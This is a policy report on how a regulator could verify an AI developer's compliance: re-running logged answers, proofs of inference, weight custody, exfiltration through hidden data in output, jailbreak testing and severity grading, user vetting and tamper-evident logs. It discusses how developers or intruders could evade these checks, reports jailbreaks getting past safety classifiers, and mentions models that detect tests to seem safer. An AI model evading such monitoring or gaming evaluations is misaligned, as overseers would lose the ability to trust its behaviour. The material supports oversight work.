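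The researchers tested the method on three open-weight models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations were honest but ran on different chips, and others had a deliberate fault. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting subtler faults took thousands of tokens. On the largest model, the method did not reliably detect the smallest faults when the range of variation accepted as honest covered several types of hardware, but it did when the checking server matched the developer's.

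A variant called Activation-DiFR compares condensed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect heavy compression of the model from only two tokens, but the developer has to modify its servers to save those records. The records also don't prove that the model generated the text, because a dishonest provider could produce an answer some other way and run the approved model over it afterward.

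Other projects try to simplify the comparison. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system in which every honest re-run gives exactly the same output, so a checker only has to see whether two outputs match. The system requires tight control of the hardware and software, which may be difficult for a developer that uses several kinds of chip. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead measures how far a run departs from an idealized calculation without rounding, because a substituted or heavily compressed model departs further than an honest one.

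Drafters who want to use re-running should pay attention to four details:

- The trusted copy must match the fingerprint of the model that evaluators tested.
- It should use the approved system instructions, not whatever instructions appear in the log. Unapproved instructions should then show up as mismatched tokens.
- A fixed rule should determine the seed in advance, or the developer might look for one that makes a false answer fit.
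- The checks must cover ordinary traffic. A developer that knew the agency checked only requests without randomness could run the approved model for those alone.

Many services also speed up their answers by letting a smaller model draft the text. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to check such answers but did not test it.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an undeclared model produces a fraction f of a service's answers. A randomly chosen answer comes from the declared model with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen answers all do so with probability (1 − f)^n. If each check is reliable, the probability of catching at least one undeclared answer is therefore:

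1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 1 percent, 299 checks give a probability of just over 95 percent.

| Share of answers from an undeclared model | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many answers the service gives, so 299 are enough for a million answers or a billion. If each answer has 500 tokens and processing costs a few dollars per million tokens, all 299 checks cost about a dollar, not counting the secure server and staff.

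A sample of 299 checks would probably have exposed a share of 1 percent or more, but a clean result doesn't make the developer 95 percent likely to be honest. If the true share were 0.1 percent, the same checks would find it only about a quarter of the time.

The undeclared answers may also be concentrated in one group of users. If one customer receives one in every 10,000 answers, all from an undeclared model, the agency would need almost 30,000 random checks for a 95 percent chance of noticing, but it could find the problem with one reliable check per customer. The agency should therefore sample each important group of users separately as well as the service as a whole.

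Real checks are imperfect, and if each one catches only 80 percent of undeclared answers, the agency needs 373 checks instead of 299. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, an honest developer has a 95 percent chance of at least one flag in 299 checks, the same as a developer that substitutes 1 percent of its answers. The agency should therefore follow up each flag with a more precise test before it accuses anyone.

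Each sampled answer also has to be long enough to judge on its own. Pooling many answers makes it easier to find a fault that affects all of them, but it could miss a compressed copy that handles 1 percent of requests.

The calculation holds only if the logs are complete. If the developer leaves out every answer from the undeclared model, sampling will not find one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device, so far only a schematic design, that would tap a data center's network cables and keep fingerprints of everything that passes, so inspectors could look for traffic missing from the logs.

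### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In principle, the agency would not need a trusted copy of the model or have to trust the chipmaker.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that identifies the exact weights, like a fingerprint. For each answer, its server then produces a proof that the answer follows from the committed weights and the customer's request. Anyone can check the proof mathematically. The checker must also confirm that the commitment belongs to the approved model, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) includes in its procedure. Otherwise the developer could give a valid proof about the wrong model.

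*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, while producing one takes most of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for every token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token answer at that rate would take more than 18 days.

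The technology is improving. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sequence, on models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. That system proves training steps, so the figures don't directly apply to serving customers. The models are also far smaller than the 229-billion-parameter model that ran on secure hardware with almost no loss of speed.

Proving only part of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme in which the server commits to all its intermediate results and the checker asks to see those along a sampled path. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds and the check about 12, though each proof is 3.4 megabytes. The checker sees only a small part of the calculation, so an error elsewhere could go undetected.

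For the next few years, an agency could more realistically ask for full proofs of a few short, important calculations than for a proof with every answer. A proof also wouldn't cover answers the developer never declared.

### Custody of the weights

A developer can serve exactly the approved model and still lose control of its weights. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so a matching fingerprint on the developer's server is no evidence that the weights haven't been stolen. The agency needs records of where the copies are, who has used them and what data has left the developer's facilities.

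Alder's hypothetical agreement already requires an inventory of copies, which should list each copy's location, fingerprint, purpose and owner. Inspectors can visit the listed systems and check the fingerprints against the inventory. They should also search some unlisted storage for copies missing from the inventory. Access logs show which accounts opened or copied a file.

#### Limits on outbound data

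Frontier models are large, so limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them makes them slow to steal. If those machines can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to remove a one-terabyte model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 25 days, so a drafter should base the limit on the compressed size.

A serving machine can't be cut off from the outside, because it has to send answers to customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied an intruder who takes over a server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. The intruder influences which words the server picks, so the answers differ slightly from what the model would have written. Re-running the model with the recorded seed can expose the difference.

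In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The researchers calculate that if a service sends out about a terabyte a day, an intruder could remove the weights of a one-terabyte model in roughly a day without the check. The check would limit the intruder to hiding less than 5 gigabytes a day, so removing the weights undetected would take more than 200 days.

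This gives a security team time to find the intruder by other means. It doesn't protect against somebody who steals a backup or walks out with a drive, and the stolen weights may still be dangerous after 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses the same problem, so better detectors may follow.

#### What an inspector could conclude

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes how inspectors can count chips and compare a data center's power use with what the declared chips should need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tracking a random sample of chips from the factory to disposal. These measures could reveal a large undeclared cluster running a model, but not weights stored on an idle disk, which uses almost no power.

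| Evidence | What an inspector could conclude | What would still be possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory with matching fingerprints | The listed systems hold the declared files. | Another copy exists on an unlisted system. |
| Access logs | Certain accounts opened or copied the weights. | An intruder used a real employee's account or altered the logs. |
| Records of outbound data | No transfer large enough to contain the weights crossed the monitored connections. | The weights left slowly or on a drive. |
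| Re-run answers | The checked answers had little room for hidden data. | The weights left by another route. |
| Chip counts and power use | The site probably has no large group of undeclared chips in operation. | Somebody runs a copy elsewhere. |

Inspectors can prove that an undeclared copy exists by finding it, but they can't prove that none exists. If they find a suspicious file, a matching fingerprint shows that it is a copy. A thief who had altered the file would avoid a match, so inspectors should also compare its weights directly with those of the original model.

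An agency should be especially careful about declaring that no theft occurred. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on a five-level RAND Corporation scale. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups but not a highly capable government. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers. Intruders with those skills may be able to erase their traces, so clean logs from a company at level 3 or below are weak evidence that nothing was stolen.

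Copying a model's abilities doesn't require its weights. In September 2026, US agencies said that six AI companies based in China had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Even a perfect inventory of the weights would not reveal such a campaign, so the developer has to look for it in customers' accounts and request patterns.

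### Which methods are ready

A drafter could write several of these methods into an agreement today. The developer would register a fingerprint for each version and let the agency re-run a random sample of answers every week. The agency would also compare answers from ordinary customer accounts as an independent warning. Attestation would also help where a separate cloud company runs the machines. Re-running needs a trial first, because the published tests used models much smaller than frontier models.

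| Method | Readiness | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of weight files | Usable now | The developer |
| Statistical comparison of answers | Usable now as a warning | None, once the agency has reference answers |
| Inventories, access logs and outbound limits | Usable now | The developer and any cloud company that stores the weights |
| Re-running logged answers | Working software, ready for a trial on a frontier model | The developer and any cloud company that serves the model |
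| Attestation | Usable now on recent chips, but weak against an owner with physical access | The chipmaker, the developer and preferably an independent cloud company |
| Audits inside secure hardware | Prototype | The chipmaker, the developer and the auditor |
| Checking answers for hidden weights | Prototype | The developer |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Prototype, too slow for routine use on large models | The developer |
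| Network taps that record all traffic | Design only | The company that runs the data center |

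## Verifying safeguards and limits on access

Even when a developer serves the approved model, the monitoring agency must check whether the safeguards work and whether only approved people can use the less restricted version. Inspectors can test both, but the results are easy to misread. For example, a passport check at sign-up doesn't show who is using the account a month later.

### Testing a claim that a safeguard works

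Anthropic's figure of over 99 percent for its new classifier is good evidence that the company fixed the bypass Amazon reported. Anthropic added that in a very small fraction of cases, the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. But the figure covers only the technique that Anthropic trained the classifier to block, so it is weak evidence about techniques nobody has reported yet.

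Anthropic's announcement also does not give the number of attempts. An inspector who makes 300 varied attempts and sees the classifier stop them all can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, up to four failures support the same conclusion. Ten failures in 1,000 would also give a block rate of 99 percent, but the true failure rate could easily be higher than 1 percent.

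The choice of test requests matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of high-risk biology cases and 80.6 percent of high-risk cybersecurity cases in tests that OpenAI had deliberately filled with difficult and borderline examples. Anthropic's 99 percent figure concerns a single known technique, while OpenAI's 80.6 percent concerns a broad mix of hard cases, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's safeguards are better.

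An inspector could test a safeguard in five steps:

1. Write secret requests that cover each kind of harm in the agreement, along with similar but harmless requests.
2. Send them to the complete public service from ordinary customer accounts.
3. Have experts judge whether each answer would actually help an attacker.
4. Pay skilled testers to look for new jailbreaks for a fixed number of hours.
5. Repeat earlier successful attacks after every change to the model or its safeguards.

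The agency should send its test requests from many accounts. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a later model, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If the agency sent 1,000 attack requests from one account, the developer's systems might soon flag that account, and the agency would then measure stricter safeguards than a new attacker would face.

#### Repeated attempts

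Suppose a classifier blocks each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It blocks all of n attempts with probability 0.99^n, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.99^n

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats a blocked request 100 times will usually be blocked each time, while someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the table's figures.

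Limiting attempts per account makes repetition harder. If the developer suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the attacker has about a 5 percent chance of getting one through first. But an attacker with 20 accounts is back at 63 percent, so the developer also needs some way to stop one person from opening many accounts.

#### Rare attacks and false alarms

A classifier with a high detection rate can also block many requests from honest users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of harmless ones, or about 50,000 a day.

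| Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | 99 | 1 |
| 9,999,900 harmless | About 50,000 | About 9.95 million |

Only about one in 500 blocked requests is harmful, so the developer can't treat a block as proof of bad intent. An honest programmer who sends 1,000 requests should expect about five to be blocked by mistake, which is enough to trigger the account limit above.

People can't review every block either. At five minutes each, 50,000 daily reviews would take more than 4,000 hours, or the work of about 520 analysts. Anthropic and OpenAI both use two stages, in which a fast system screens the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more careful AI model. If the second stage cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and still flagged 99 percent of the harmful requests it received, about 500 harmless and 98 harmful requests would remain. Seven analysts could review those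 in a day.

Alder's agreement should therefore contain three more terms:

- An account limit: Alder pauses an account after five blocks in one day that the second stage has confirmed.
- A response time: an analyst reviews the paused account within four hours, the deadline that already applies to serious misuse alerts.
- A false alarm ceiling: Alder blocks no more than 0.5 percent of all requests in a month.

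Alder's existing limit of 50 refusals in 1,000 harmless programming requests applies only to the agency's test. The same 5 percent rate across the whole service would block half a million harmless requests a day. The agency can check the new ceiling without reading any conversations. Almost all blocks are false alarms at these rates, so it can use the total share of blocked requests to estimate the false alarm rate. The ceiling should be suspended during a large attack, when many blocks may be justified.

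### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for the company's earlier models. A larger margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent, but it also interrupts more legitimate work.

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers try to distinguish:

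| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, or sabotage of power and water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, or finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
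| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws and analyzing malware | Allow |

An inspector should report a separate result for each category of request. If a tester gets a low-risk request past the classifier, the attempt has entered the safety margin but hasn't necessarily produced anything dangerous. If a ransomware request gets through, the safeguard has failed at its main task. A single average could hide that failure if the classifier correctly blocked hundreds of minor requests.

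The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability research depends on what other models can do, so it moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. An agreement should list the comparison models and set a date for updating it. Otherwise the developer could reclassify a failed test as low risk.

Developers also adjust the margin after release. Anthropic, for example, changed Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocked many fewer harmless requests. That is a reasonable improvement for users, but the same kind of change could let more harmful requests through. Under Alder's agreement, such a change would count as weakening a safeguard, and Alder would have to repeat the tests before making it.

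### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the Fable 5 bypass was, and they had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic has since proposed one with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

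- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public method receives the full score.

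The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same result today would score CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

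The scale would have narrowed the June dispute to a testable question. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, which would mean the capability gain was close to zero rather than high, as the other account implied. CAISI could have given the same programs to the weaker models and compared the results.

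Drafters shouldn't leave the scoring to the developer, which has an interest in a low score. Alder could propose a level within one day of reproducing a jailbreak, and the agency could then test the claim and change the level. While they disagreed, the higher of their two levels would determine how quickly Alder had to respond.

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but only "upon confirmation of severity". An agreement should also limit how long confirmation may take. It could require Alder to contain a CJS-4 jailbreak within four hours of reproducing it and a CJS-3 jailbreak within one day, if necessary by switching off the affected function. Alder's general seven-day deadline would apply to less severe jailbreaks. Its low reporting threshold would stay the same.

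### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. Such jailbreaks have become harder to find in some systems. The evidence from 2026 is also mixed:

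| System and subject | Tester and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biology | UK AISI experts | A universal jailbreak took 10 minutes to find and apply on one system and over seven hours on the other. |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity | UK AISI, a few hours and then about two more days | Testers obtained answers to single harmful requests within hours. They later got through several steps of longer tasks, but couldn't reliably complete them. |
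| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, cybersecurity | Public competition, about 100,000 attempts | Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that each worked on one task. |
| Mostly the same version of Opus 4.8, cybersecurity | Trajectory Labs, several days | Testers exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser and completed some simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. |
| GPT-5.6, cybersecurity | UK AISI, several rounds | Testers found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. |

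The results for Fable 5 and the modified Opus 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and OpenAI published the results for GPT-5.6. UK AISI warned that its interim results on Fable 5 can't be compared directly with its tests of other safeguards. In the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI's testers could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' label for each request, which a real attacker couldn't.

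UK AISI got further in a few hours of work than the public competition did in 100,000 attempts. Competition participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point after being blocked. The number of attempts is therefore a poor way to describe a test, and an agreement should instead specify the testers' skills, their working hours and what they can see.

Some tests are more useful for comparing models because they use the same attacker on each model. Anthropic built an automated tester that completed 73 percent of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Both companies designed their own tests, so an agency would want to run them itself or use different ones.

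Automated tests also need a way to check whether an apparent success is real. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four types of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals and had three AI judges vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but attacks that adapted to the models' replies succeeded much more often than fixed ones. An agency that reused a fixed list of test requests would probably overestimate how well the safeguards work.

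Strong protection in one area doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. UK AISI usually found models much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. It attributes good safeguards mainly to the effort a developer puts into them, which is a reason to test each promise separately. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models can detect a test and appear safer than they are, so a good result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

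The next test may disprove a promise that a model has no universal jailbreak. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported in GPT-5.6, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones. Anthropic claims, more realistically, that its classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Alder could promise that three experts chosen by the agency, each working for 40 hours with ordinary customer access, will find no universal jailbreak. The agency should repeat the test every three months because attackers' methods improve.

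### Checking who has access

Tests of the public version reveal little about versions with fewer safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, notes that OpenAI's models completed the same set of prompts between 1.5 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the variant and the account's access tier. For the most permissive versions, the main safeguard is deciding who gets an account.

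OpenAI gives vetted cyber defenders access to AI models through its Daybreak program. The program's Red tier includes OpenAI's specially trained cybersecurity models for authorized vulnerability research and security testing. Access depends on identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, according to The Next Web.

Drafters should decide which facts about a user they need, because each one requires a different check.

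| Fact | Possible check | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An official document matched with a live photograph | The person may lend the account to someone else. |
| Organization | Company registers, and a call to a number found independently | A real organization may employ a dishonest person. |
| Nationality | A passport | The person may have a second nationality. |
| Location | Internet address and payment details | Software can disguise a location, and location doesn't establish nationality. |

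An inspector can repeat the checks on a random sample of approved users. If 5 percent of Alder's 5,000 possible partner users shouldn't have access, a sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The agency could also send in test applicants with false details to see whether Alder rejects them.

The inspector should also ask for a list of exemptions. In a 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic allowed some users to access models without the usual classifier restrictions. Exempting researchers can be sensible, but an agreement that covers only named product tiers might not cover such exemptions.

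#### What the June nationality rule would have required

The June directive took effect before Anthropic could check anyone's nationality. To keep serving Americans, the company would have needed:

- a definition of "foreign national" that settled the position of dual citizens and permanent residents;
- verified documents for individual users;
- certificates from business customers about which employees could use the models;
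- similar information from companies that built products on the models; and
- software that blocked everyone who hadn't yet passed the check.

This would have taken time even with good software. If a service had a million users and an automatic check settled 95 percent of cases, staff would still have to examine the other 50,000. At ten minutes each, that would take about 200 people a week.

A workable order could have blocked unverified users and restored their access as they passed the check. It could also have started with a list of approved organizations, as Commerce did two weeks later. If drafters think they may need a nationality rule in an emergency, they have to arrange the checks before the release. An outside verification company could limit the data Alder holds by examining each user's passport, telling Alder only whether the user qualifies, and then deleting its copy.

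#### Resellers and stolen accounts

Many people use a model through another company's product, so the developer sees the company's account but not the person. OpenAI lets business customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. The identifier can be a code that stands for one user without naming them. If that user misbehaves, OpenAI can act against them without affecting the company's other customers.

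An agreement for a dangerous model should make this option mandatory. A dishonest reseller could still give one person many codes, or many people the same code. Inspectors could buy access from the reseller, send test requests from two accounts and check that the developer receives two different codes. They should also look for unauthorized sellers, such as the unofficial services that Zhang and colleagues studied.

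Vetting users does not prevent someone else from using a stolen account. OpenAI requires individual members of its cyber defense program to turn on stronger account security to keep access to its most capable cyber models. Alder could require a physical security key for each partner login and a new check whenever a user changes devices. Inspectors could then select a sample of former partner employees and confirm that their accounts no longer work. These measures would not stop an authorized user from copying an answer and sending it to someone else.

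### Tamper-evident logs

Most of these checks depend on the developer's logs, which it could edit before an inspection. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible because each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before. For entry n, the software calculates:

fingerprint n = H(entry n, fingerprint n − 1)

H is the function that produces the fingerprint. If Alder changed entry 500, the fingerprints of that entry and every later one would change.

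Alder could still rewrite the chain from entry 500 onward. To prevent this, it should send the newest fingerprint to the agency every hour. Any later rewriting would produce a different fingerprint, so Alder would have at most an hour to alter an entry undetected.

The chain doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when Alder wrote them. The agency can test for missing entries by sending its own requests and looking for them in the log. As with re-run answers, about 300 requests would probably reveal whether Alder had left out 1 percent of entries at random, but not whether it had left out one favored customer, so inspectors should also compare the log with billing records.

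Checking a few entries doesn't require a copy of the whole log. If Alder arranges the fingerprints in a tree, with each one combining the two below it, it can prove that an entry belongs to a day's log of 10 million by supplying about 24 fingerprints. Certificate Transparency, a public system for catching wrongly issued website certificates, works this way.

#### How long to keep records

Under a 30-day retention rule like Anthropic's for Fable 5, a slow inspector could arrive after the evidence has gone. An agreement can set different periods for different records:

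| Record | Suggested period |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 30 days, with inspections at least every two weeks |
| Conversations behind a serious misuse alert | Until the case closes, plus two years |
| Request times, model versions and classifier decisions, without the text | The length of the agreement, plus two years |
| Identity documents | Until the check is complete |

The agency should also be able to order Alder to preserve the records of a named account while it investigates.

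Alder can delete conversations without breaking the chain if it stores the text separately and puts only a fingerprint in the log, calculated from the text and a long random number. It then deletes both the text and the number. If the fingerprint were calculated from the text alone, somebody could guess a short message, calculate its fingerprint and confirm the guess.

#### Asking questions without reading conversations

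Inspectors can answer most questions about compliance without seeing what users wrote.

| Question | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Did the classifier run on every request? | Hourly counts of requests and classifier decisions |
| Did analysts review alerts in time? | Alert and review times, with codes instead of names |
| Do the safeguards miss attacks? | Results from the agency's own test accounts |
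| Did a partner share a login? | Login times and devices for that partner |
| Did an analyst close a case for a good reason? | The relevant excerpt, without personal details |

The agency could write each query, and Alder could run it on its own servers while the monitor watched. Even totals can expose a person. If one query counts the flagged accounts at a company and another leaves out one employee, the difference reveals whether that employee was flagged. Alder can refuse to give totals for small groups and add a small random number to the others. A random error of about ten hardly affects a count of 50,000 but hides any one account. The agreement also has to limit repeated queries, because averaging many answers would remove the random error.

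Reading random conversations would be a poor way to find missed attacks in any case. In the earlier example, the classifier missed one harmful request among almost 10 million answers. An inspector who read 10,000 of those answers would have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it.

### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and politics. If a government agency can search the logs, officials may be tempted to look for critics, journalists' sources or immigration violations. Some users would stop asking sensitive questions even if nobody misused this access. Identity checks also end anonymous use and create a collection of documents that thieves would want.

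Developers already store conversations and scan them for misuse, but government access would put users at greater risk because a government can imprison them, not just close their accounts. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Users could make a similar argument about their conversations, and an agreement between a developer and an agency can't waive their rights.

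A better reply is to design the inspection so that officials rarely need to read private text. An agreement could allow the agency to use the logs only to check compliance, and require that its queries be recorded in the same tamper-evident log and their number published each year. The third-party monitor could read the few necessary excerpts and give officials only its findings. These rules reduce the danger, although a later government could try to change them.

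The agency should treat the two versions of Alder 4 differently. Partner organizations choose to use a more dangerous model, so their contracts can allow inspection and they can warn their employees about it. Members of the public have not agreed to such terms, so the agency should rely on counts and its own test accounts, and should need a warrant to read an identifiable person's conversation. The agency will therefore miss some misuse of the public version, though Alder's analysts may still find it.

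## Inspecting companies and punishing breaches

When CFIUS finds that a company has broken its mitigation agreement, it usually asks the company to correct the problem and seldom imposes a fine. It has published nine penalties since 2018, and the largest came about three years after the breaches. An AI developer may replace its model several times in three years, so a release agreement needs much quicker responses.

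### The published penalties

The nine actions on the enforcement page of CFIUS add up to about $91 million.

| Year | Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A company repeatedly broke its agreement, including by failing to set up required security policies and file adequate reports. | $1 million |
| 2019 | A company failed to restrict and monitor access to protected data under an interim order. | $750,000 |
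| 2023 | A company twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. | $990,000 |
| 2023 | A foreign investor missed the deadline for selling its stake. | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Another foreign investor missed the deadline for selling its stake. | $100,000 |
| 2024 | Companies failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. | $18 million |
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. | $60 million |
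| 2024 | An investor submitted five material misstatements, including forged documents and signatures. | $1.25 million |
| 2024 | A company's majority shareholders removed its independent directors, leaving the security director's seat vacant. | $8.5 million |

The misstatement case concerned a filing, not a mitigation agreement. CFIUS imposed the highest fine the rules then allowed, which comes to $250,000 per misstatement.

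The amounts don't follow an obvious scale. The missing website statements drew a larger penalty than the failure to protect data in 2019, although CFIUS identified aggravating factors: managers were involved, nobody had disclosed the problem, and the company lacked compliance procedures and training. In the two cases about late sales, CFIUS made allowance for difficult markets during the pandemic.

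The $18 million case combined a fine with a structural remedy. The foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary that held the sensitive assets. CFIUS may waive part of the fine once the sale and other corrective steps are complete, which gives the buyer a reason to finish them.

### Penalties missing from the list

CFIUS's annual report for 2024 lists five penalties, four for breaches of mitigation agreements and one for misstatements. Its enforcement page lists only three of the breaches and the misstatement case for that year, so the missing penalty was for a breach. Debevoise's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) also found details of only four penalties, and CFIUS had not added the fifth to the page by July 2026.

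For 2023 too, Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024) gives one more penalty than the page lists. CFIUS has therefore probably imposed 11 penalties since 2018, or 10 if both annual totals include T-Mobile, which received its notice of penalty in 2023 and settled in 2024.

Confidentiality is the most likely explanation for the gaps. Treasury officials told GAO that they may delay publishing a penalty to keep the transaction and the companies secret.

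CFIUS has disclosed no fine for 2025. Its annual report for that year mentions two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing, but no penalties. The statute requires the report to describe any action to impose penalties, so the omission is fairly good evidence that there were none, though it isn't proof, given the gaps in earlier years. CFIUS may still fine companies for things they did in 2025.

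### The T-Mobile case

T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018 for its merger with Sprint, because a foreign company would own much of the combined business. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to take appropriate measures to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents of unauthorized access promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit any harm.

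T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said that the incidents affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never left the law enforcement community. It also said it had reported the incidents promptly. CFIUS disagreed and concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

CFIUS issued T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled the case for $60 million in 2024. It could name the company because T-Mobile had publicly disclosed the agreement. The fine is by far the largest CFIUS has published, but it equals less than seven hours of T-Mobile's 2023 revenue, which was about $78.6 billion. The publicity may have hurt the company more than the fine did.

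The reporting failure is especially relevant to AI because a developer that learns of a jailbreak or a stolen password may want to understand it fully before telling anyone, while the agency needs to know at once. Alder's agreement could allow a short first report of the known facts, followed by a full account within a week, and not count an honest mistake in the first report as a breach.

### Findings without a fine

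CFIUS can also send a company a "Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal" letter to notify it that the monitoring agencies have found one or more violations. At that point, the agencies have either decided against further action or need more information before deciding on a penalty. If the company breaks the rules again, CFIUS may count the earlier violation against it.

CFIUS says it has generally used these letters for first-time, inadvertent and limited violations that did no harm to national security and had little potential to do so. It also considers whether the company reported the problem itself, repaired it quickly and cooperated. Its published examples include:

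- failing to keep protected information on a separate network;
- transferring assets to a company controlled by certain foreign persons, in violation of an order; and
- failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

These sound much like conduct for which other companies paid millions. The difference may be the amount of data or how the companies behaved afterward, but the one-line descriptions don't reveal it. A company reading them would struggle to predict whether its own breach would lead to a letter or a fine.

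For many violations, the main response is a remediation plan setting out how the company will prevent a recurrence. The monitoring agencies can agree on one without the rest of the committee. Energy Department officials, for instance, required more training and internal controls after some unintentional but worrying violations. When Defense Department officials learned of a serious violation, they had the company bring in an outside auditor to establish the extent of the violation and asked the company to preserve its records.

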